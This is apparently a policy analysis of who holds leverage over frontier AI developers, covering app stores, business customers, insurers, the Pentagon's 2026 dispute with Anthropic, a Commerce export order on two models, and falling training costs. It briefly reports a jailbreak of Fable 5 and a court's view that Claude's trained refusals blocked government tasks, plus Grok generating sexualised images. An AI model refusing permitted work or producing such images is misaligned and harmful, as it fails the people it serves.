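Apple and Google have set some conditions on AI apps, mainly about content, children and privacy. In 2023 Apple held up an update to BlueMail, an email app that used OpenAI's technology, because it might show children unsuitable text. Apple asked for a higher age rating or a content filter, and approved the update after the developer gave assurances about moderation. Since 2024 Google Play has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results. Apple's rules require an app to get permission before it shares personal data with another company's AI.

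An app store's rules can change what a company does in its app without changing much elsewhere. Apple removed Parler from its store in January 2021, the month Amazon stopped hosting it, and let it return that May with stronger moderation. Parler then hid some posts on iPhones but left them visible on its website.

Apple and Google are also cautious about removing popular apps. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of women and children, three American senators asked them to remove Grok and the social network X from their app stores, but both apps stayed. xAI restricted the image tool within days, but Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and other governments were investigating, so it is hard to tell how much any pressure from the stores contributed.

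None of these rules requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or delay its training. Store reviewers would struggle to enforce such a requirement because they examine the app, but the model runs on the developer's servers. The developer can replace the model without submitting a new version of the app.

A government could give the app stores a more useful task. From January 2027, a California law passed in 2025 will require operating systems to send apps each user's age group, which will make it harder for developers to claim they did not know a user was a child. This works because Apple and Google have the information required, whereas they have no comparable information about safety testing.

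### The six tests

| Test | App stores | WhatsApp | Cloud marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential? | For phone apps, but websites still work | Only for some small assistants | For many business sales |
| Few sources? | Two | One in much of Europe | Three large ones |
| Slow to replace? | Minutes for a loyal user, years for a new phone system | Minutes for a loyal user | Often months for a large customer |
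| Able to act together? | Only with legal cover | No need | Only with legal cover |
| Able to afford the threat? | Yes for a small app, less so for ChatGPT | Not in Europe under the June order | Yes, but they would lose fees and compute sales |
| Able to see compliance? | Only what the app does | Only what the chatbot does | Only how customers use the model |

App stores have the most leverage over a new developer, because its future users do not yet know its name. Cloud marketplaces probably have more leverage than app stores over an established developer such as Anthropic, but the three companies that run them also supply its compute and would risk losing that business in a dispute.

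AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, could reduce the leverage of several of these owners. In October 2025, OpenAI launched a browser, Atlas, in which its agent can use websites for people who never open Google's search page. Website owners may resist, as Amazon did in November 2025 when it sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users.

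Developers are more dependent on Apple and Google on phones, because those companies decide whether an agent may read the screen or press buttons in other apps. A casual user who wants to book a train will probably ask whichever assistant can already do it. If that is usually Siri or Gemini, control of the operating system could matter more for agents than it has for chatbots.

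## Can customers make developers change their conduct?

Customers have already changed some of developers' conduct. To sell Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, Anthropic went through 18 months of security vetting and offered a dedicated version, Claude Gov, under looser rules than its commercial product, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon later asked for something Anthropic would not sell, and the resulting dispute is the best test so far of how much power a customer has.

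### Large as a group, small one by one

Kahn reports that businesses paying by usage supplied $13.1 billion, or about 80%, of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. OpenAI depends less on businesses. It said in March 2026 that they supplied more than 40% of its revenue, and most of the rest comes from individual ChatGPT subscribers.

Anthropic's business customers could ruin it if they acted together, but no single customer could. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%, and the five largest together supplied about a quarter. Nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year, and 250 of them pay at least $10 million, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive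 — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026).

Growth makes each customer matter even less. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing for the company. At that rate, new sales would replace the revenue from a customer worth 10% of the total in about four weeks, and from the five largest customers in about ten weeks. A customer's threat to leave would therefore put little pressure on Anthropic to delay a model.

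### How easily can a business leave?

Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or end the agreement with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic is trying to secure longer commitments by offering lower rates to businesses that sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Businesses that accept give up their main threat, which is to leave.

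How hard it is to switch models depends on what a business uses them for. An engineer can often redirect a program to another developer's model by changing a few lines of code. But a bank that has approved Claude for reading loan applications must test the new model on the same documents, rewrite instructions that worked well with the old one, retrain staff and get its compliance department to approve the change. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has 54% of the business market for AI coding, and argues that customers have built it so deeply into their software and compliance systems that even a better rival model would not displace it. PitchBook also predicts that a lead on benchmarks will lose half its value in six to twelve months, and that switching costs will last longer.

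Other comments suggest that Anthropic has not yet reached this position. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says the company still has to become almost impossible to replace. Mowshowitz links the slower third quarter to problems with data retention in Anthropic's Fable model, customers' dislike of three Opus models and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. Customers can evidently shift some of their spending within a few months without cancelling anything.

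In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, which gives some evidence of how quickly large customers can switch developers. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days. Some civilian agencies may have had no replacement ready, so their speed shows only that they could stop using Claude. Still, a range of days to half a year is a reasonable guide for other large organisations, though switching could take much longer if the new supplier had to start an 18-month clearance process.

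When customers leave without saying why, a developer can see that usage has fallen but may not know whether the cause was price, quality or a policy they disliked.

### Who answers for the model's work?

Some customers own assets that a developer cannot easily build. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) use the term *accountability asset* for a complementary asset that makes a model's output legitimate, open to review and traceable to someone responsible for it. Examples are an accountant's signature, the records that support an audit, and a hospital's official patient files.

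Hydari and Muzaffar's argument depends on how much it costs to check the output and how easily responsibility for it can pass to someone else. If a model copies figures from invoices into a spreadsheet, a clerk can check the result cheaply and the business can buy the service from anyone. But checking an opinion on a company's accounts takes skilled work, and a licensed auditor has to take responsibility for it. Hydari and Muzaffar expect the audit firm to keep control of the evidence and the signature even if an AI agent does most of the work. In Teece's terms the assets are cospecialised, because the model lets each auditor handle more work and the auditor's signature makes the model's work usable.

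An audit firm that uses a developer's model could demand detailed logs, or a warning before the developer changes the model. One firm might not get these alone, but a professional regulator could solve the coordination problem by requiring every firm to ask for the same things. Liability cover could give firms similar leverage, because a client may refuse AI-assisted advice unless someone has promised to pay for mistakes.

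This arrangement gives customers more say over a model's records than over how its developer trains it. An auditor who checks every figure in accounts prepared by a model does not learn whether that model could help someone make a weapon. The arrangement may even reduce the developer's incentive to be careful, because the professional who signs the work takes much of the blame when it is wrong.

Developers can also gain leverage. In their earlier article, Hydari and Muzaffar point out that a company whose agent receives the customer's request can choose which specialist tools to use, and can later replace them with its own. They also warn of *rule debt*, the future work a business creates when it moves its rules out of controlled software and into instructions for an AI agent. Nobody may own, test or track those instructions. Such a business would probably find it harder to switch developers,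 because it would first have to work out which rules it relied on. These arguments are still theoretical, supported by worked examples from fields such as law, auditing and medicine rather than by data on what businesses have done.

### Have insurers set conditions?

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to care about them that chipmakers lack. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical equipment, and its approval became a common requirement for products. An insurer could in principle refuse to cover an AI developer that skipped a safety test.

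So far insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions affect businesses that use AI before they affect developers. A business that loses its cover may buy less AI or ask the developer to promise compensation, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for some copyright claims.

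Developers' own insurance is small compared with what they might owe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books cost five times the $300 million figure. Anthropic warns in its listing documents that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An insurer gains little leverage by threatening to withhold cover if it cannot offer enough, and a developer with as much cash as Anthropic can pay moderate claims itself.

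A few specialist insurers do set conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These requirements could affect how companies build products on top of models, but they give the insurer no say over the next training run at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a human decision.

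The department had asked Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the refusal to the department by arguing that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could reveal about Americans from data the government may already collect. The department replied that elected leaders and military commanders, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful weapon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said Anthropic had suggested that the department could call it in real time to request an exception. A commander would have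 good reason to dislike having to make that call during a battle.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop its contractors from working with the company. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

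Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, so the announcement, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its compute. The formal designations of 3 March were narrower, excluding Anthropic's products from defence systems and from contractors' work on those systems.

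### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| | California district court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for national security systems, known as section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
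| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and one designation | The other designation |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Yes, it received prompt notice and could respond afterwards |
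| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | The department |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The main evidence was a four-page memo in which Michael said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The same restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the government had praised Claude and granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. Lin also noted that the department had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling the company a danger to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

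Lin also found the technical case weak. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the department, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what users type. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. In any case, Section 3252 did not allow a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and the department had no record of considering milder measures. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

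In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority focused on what Anthropic does before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the company trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. In the majority's view, the department could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would follow instructions. The majority considered this a covered security risk and concluded that the First Amendment did not protect Anthropic from the consequences of rejecting a contract term.

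The courts treated some of the same events very differently. One refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The question about the military operation came from an Anthropic executive's comment to a contractor, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection. These facts make deliberate sabotage unlikely, but they do less to address the majority's concern, because a model could fail a commander at a bad moment even if its developer meant no harm.

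Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, she had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision, while Katsas and Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The definition covers anyone who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. There is a good argument for reading the last phrase in light of the hostile acts listed before it. Anthropic had openly told the department what it would not allow, which is unlike sabotage. But the words "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" give the majority's broader reading some support.

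On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling prevents it from enforcing the wider boycott.

### What did the Pentagon gain?

The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to drop either exception. Losing the contract cost the company little. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, which equals about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two days at the average rate for the first half of the year. Accepting the department's terms might have hurt the company more, because researchers who objected could easily have moved to another employer.

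The pressure on other companies was far more dangerous to Anthropic. It told the court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's entire value. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, after only four weeks, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have held out against a year-long boycott.

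The Pentagon had little leverage as a customer because both sides had good alternatives. Anthropic had other buyers, and Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers. The Pentagon became more threatening when it used the government's power over everyone else who dealt with Anthropic. Lin made a similar distinction in law, finding that the measures exercised sovereign power rather than the ordinary power to end a contract.

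Rival developers gave the department more of what it wanted. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February, according to Axios. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful purposes and refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also kept control of its safety systems and said its cleared staff would be involved. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a message to his employees. His criticism is strongest on weapons, because a limit that repeats the department's policy disappears if the department changes the policy.

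Ordinary customers may have had some influence here. The day after the ban, Claude became the top free app on Apple's American chart, and many people said they were leaving ChatGPT. Within days OpenAI and the department added a sentence against the intentional surveillance of Americans. The wording was close to one of the exceptions for which the department had punished Anthropic. OpenAI's employees had also objected, so the change can't be attributed to customers alone.

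The September ruling also benefited the department by serving as a warning to other suppliers. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, although the ruling does not require that. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that companies may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a supply chain risk. A developer that depends on government work could now decide that a usage restriction is not worth the risk, even if nobody has threatened the developer.

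In making these gains, the department gave up a model that Hegseth himself had credited with "exquisite capabilities", and some contractors had to rebuild products that contained it. Other parts of the government soon wanted Anthropic's newer technology. In April the company offered officials access to Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Relations remained poor, and in June the government restricted exports of two Anthropic models.

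### Do customers want safer models?

Most business customers press hardest on what affects their own costs. AI bills alarmed many companies in spring 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The article cites a survey by the consulting firm Bain in which 40% of companies reported that AI had reduced their costs by less than 10%. Customers with this complaint ask for lower prices, and a developer that has to cut prices has less money for safety work.

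Demands for reliability are more helpful. A company does not want an AI agent to delete its files or invent figures in its accounts, so it has good reason to prefer a developer that prevents such failures. This incentive is much weaker when the harm would fall on others. A software company gains almost nothing from a test of whether its coding model could also help design a virus, but the test may delay the model and raise its price.

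Safeguards can also put customers off. Keeping records of how people use a model makes it easier for a developer to investigate misuse, but many businesses want their data deleted quickly. Fried reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation by competitors. At the third quarter's rate of revenue, that share would be worth $850 million to $1.2 billion in three months, so enforcing its rules on these customers costs Anthropic far more than refusing the Pentagon did.

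Hegseth's January memo applied the same clause to every AI supplier, so none could win the department's business by offering weaker terms. A buyer concerned about safety could copy this approach. But Hegseth used it to remove restrictions, and another government could use its purchasing power the same way.

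## What did the US government gain by restricting two Anthropic models?

A developer also needs legal permission to offer its models, which only the government can give. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department withheld this permission for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off within five hours. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later in return for several commitments, most of which extended work Anthropic was already doing. The government probably gained less from these commitments than from the effect on other developers, who now had reason to take its requests seriously.

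### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable 5, passes requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

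Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way past a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

On 12 June officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and provided no details of the threat. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the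 model.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to have a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including those in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick while Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. On 26 June the department let more than 100 American companies and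 agencies use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Amazon's part in the order

Amazon could not have stopped Fable 5 on its own, but it had researchers who could test the model and a chief executive who could reach the Treasury secretary within hours. A supplier with little leverage can therefore have a large effect by informing a government that has more leverage.

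Amazon also develops its own models, but the evidence that it wanted to hurt a competitor is weak. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly, and it promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Even so, developers may now hesitate to let business partners test their models early, so serious flaws could take longer to find.

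### What Anthropic promised

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the letter of 30 June set three conditions: Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail and acknowledges that the commitments combine existing work with new proposals.

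| Commitment | Before the order | What Anthropic added |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests | Classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation | A new one that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases |
| Early government access | Nearly two years of testing before release | Wider access to models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help |
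| Information sharing | Published reports on misuse | Quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and reports before publication |
| Joint research | Joint testing with government partners | Dedicated teams and an undisclosed amount of compute |

Anthropic had also offered some of this in principle before the order. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers report distillation attacks to a government agency and share details of their security on request. The clearest additions are the new classifier, the research teams and the compute.

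The classifier probably did little to stop attackers. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. Sacks described the jailbreak as far more dangerous, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check his claim. The new classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

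The government's more valuable gain was keeping the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) criticises the letter for giving no criteria for restoring them and no right to a hearing or an appeal. The law firm had represented a company that sued over the order, but its description of the letter's terms matches the news reports. It also points out that an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing" of AI models, ten days before the Commerce Department demanded a licence.

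### Is using a model an export?

The June order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence without first publishing a rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether export law covered what the letter restricted. The law treats some transfers inside the United States as *deemed exports*. For example, if an American company gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in California, the law counts that as an export to Canada. But this applies only if the company *releases* the technology or source code to the foreign person.

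The essay argues that ordinary use of a model is not a release. The user sends a request to a server and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

The government could reply that ordinary access is enough for distillation. In response, the essay compares such access to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to source code.

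*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the government's position more plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop certain controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, including their answers to harmless questions. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access. Its members evidently doubted that existing law covered it.

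The order probably had a strong legal basis for foreign employees who could access the weights, since anyone who has the weights has the technology. Its legal basis was much weaker for a customer in Toronto who wanted help with a contract. The November rule on rented chips mostly avoids this problem because it requires a licence to ship the chips but not to use them.

No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It relied on Anthropic's models and had developers in Canada, who fell directly under the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*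 (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned. The government can therefore use the same power again without a ruling against it, and a short order may always end before a judge can rule.

### Why did Anthropic move this time?

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February and sued within weeks, but in June it complied with the restrictions the same evening and did not go to court. The six tests explain much of this difference in response.

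Anthropic needed a licence to sell the two models, and only one office could issue it, whereas other customers could replace the Pentagon. Anthropic could have asked a court to suspend the order, but in the Pentagon case that took four weeks, longer than the whole June dispute.

The government also needed less help from other companies with the June order, which bound Anthropic directly, than with Hegseth's wider boycott, which depended on contractors and cloud companies cutting their ties with Anthropic. Anyone could check compliance by seeing whether the models were online. Government researchers could also test the new classifier, but a promise to cooperate on future protocols is much harder to verify.

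Continued defiance would have been expensive for Anthropic even without the criminal penalties. The company earned roughly $130 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. If the two models would have added a tenth to that, Anthropic lost about $230 million in the 18 days without them, more than the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. If technical leads fade at the rate PitchBook expects, each month offline would also have reduced the value of Anthropic's lead by 6% to 11%.

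Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests that open hostility with the administration could have blocked the sale. At the company's spring valuation, a 1% fall would have cost shareholders nearly $10 billion.

Sustaining the ban was the test the government passed least comfortably. The shutdown took a tool away from American companies and from Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic's decision to shut the models for everyone made the ban more damaging for the government, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, acknowledges that the decision may also have served a political purpose. A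 developer that could check nationality would face a narrower ban, which the government could keep in place for longer.

### Would Anthropic have agreed anyway?

Shared interests explain many of the commitments well. Two days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic already tested its models with the government and expected to keep repairing the models' safeguards. It might have offered more joint research even without a threat.

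But the legal order, not shared interests, must have caused the shutdown. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and failed. Anthropic withdrew it that night while still insisting that the order was wrong. The technical evidence had not changed in those hours.

The security professionals' open letter may be why the government relented. On 14 June, more than 80 of them, including executives at Nvidia and Adobe, asked it to lift the restrictions. The letter may have made the ban more embarrassing, but the talks were at an impasse two days later, and Fable 5 stayed offline for another two weeks. Officials also demanded new safeguards, which they would have had little reason to do if the letter had persuaded them that the threat was imaginary.

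The size of the demand probably mattered as much as the government's leverage. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to give up limits that the company treated as matters of principle. In June, officials settled for a classifier that blocks one technique, far less than the unbreakable safeguards they had reportedly wanted. The episode shows that export controls can make a developer withdraw a model quickly and accept modest conditions. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have allowed its models to be used in autonomous weapons to get Fable 5 back.

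### The effect on other developers

While Anthropic's models were restricted, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to release it first to partners the government had approved, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused, so the government got a delay without issuing another order. An official told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the government's pre-release reviews can be after its treatment of Anthropic, which had cooperated with such a review.

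In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the talks with Anthropic, made the threat explicit. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael said the government had imposed export controls within two hours of Anthropic's refusal to pull back a model. This fits the June timetable only if he was counting from a refusal after about 3:20 p.m., more than two hours after the government's call.

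Michael spoke the day after the first full meeting of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI. As a vice chair, he handles the government's relationship with developers and how they report incidents. Developers therefore report problems to someone who has publicly endorsed using export controls to punish those that don't cooperate. This gives them a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to say less about problems the government might never find. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had warned in June that the order could make developers less open with officials.

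### Was the order retaliation?

There are good reasons to suspect a political motive. Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Judge Lin warned in the Pentagon case in August that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

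There is also evidence of a genuine security concern. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to an earlier Mythos model beyond the 111 that officials had approved, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. The government also lifted the controls within three weeks, which suggests it was not pursuing a vendetta. Security fears and hostility could both have influenced the order, but it is hard to tell how much each mattered because the order is secret.

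In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) thinks the process was inadequate whatever the motive. He proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against industry influence. The agency would apply the same process to every developer and could choose a remedy milder than a worldwide shutdown. He also wants a way for allied countries to recognise each other's reviews.

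One objection is that companies or politicians would capture the agency. Rasser replies that the present system is already open to capture, because officials acted on one company's unverified claims about another's product. He is right that a permanent body of testers could have checked Amazon's report before anyone shut down a model. But a hostile president could still appoint loyal officials to run the agency, and they would have clear legal authority for orders that now rest on doubtful law. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the agency to show the developer its evidence and guaranteeing a court hearing within days. The developer could then overturn a vindictive order more easily, but would find it harder to resist one backed by good evidence.

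## What weakens these kinds of leverage over time?

The government could take Fable 5 off the market in June because Anthropic had never published the model's weights. By 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that scored higher than Fable 5 on a broad index of benchmarks, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). After that, no order to Anthropic could have kept that level of ability from the public. Open weights, cheaper training and automated research each weaken the holders of several assets at once.

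### How quickly does training get cheaper?

Better algorithms and better data let a developer train a model of a given ability with less compute each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, estimates that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, so researchers infer the trend from a small number of models. Many earlier estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of roughly threefold to fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei.

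Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *a* each year, and a rule limits one developer to 1/*G* of the compute that the leader uses today. The developer reaches the leader's present level after

$$t=\frac{\ln G}{\ln a}$$

years. With a ninth of the leader's compute and a threefold annual fall, that takes two years, because 3 × 3 = 9. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate it takes about eleven months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached some level of ability with less compute than any before them. Its sixtyfold rate would cut the wait to a little over six months.

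But the leader can use the same methods. After two years it applies them to at least nine times as much compute as the restricted developer has, so the gap in compute is as large as ever. The lag in time does get shorter. If the leader's compute also grows by a factor *g* each year and the ratio between the two stays at *G*, the lag is

$$\frac{\ln G}{\ln a+\ln g}$$

The United States has six times as much compute as China, and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, so compute alone implies that Chinese models lag by 18 months. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, the implied lag falls to about nine months, and if it improves tenfold, to about six, which is much closer to the actual gap.

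The leader may even gain more from a new method than its followers do. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute in small training runs, but only a twenty-sixth in runs thirty times larger. Even the largest of these experiments were tiny by commercial standards, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

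The leader's advantage does not help a regime that wants to prevent anyone from having a particular ability. If the compute needed for that ability falls tenfold each year, the regime would have to cut its compute limit by 90% every year.

### Weights that nobody can recall

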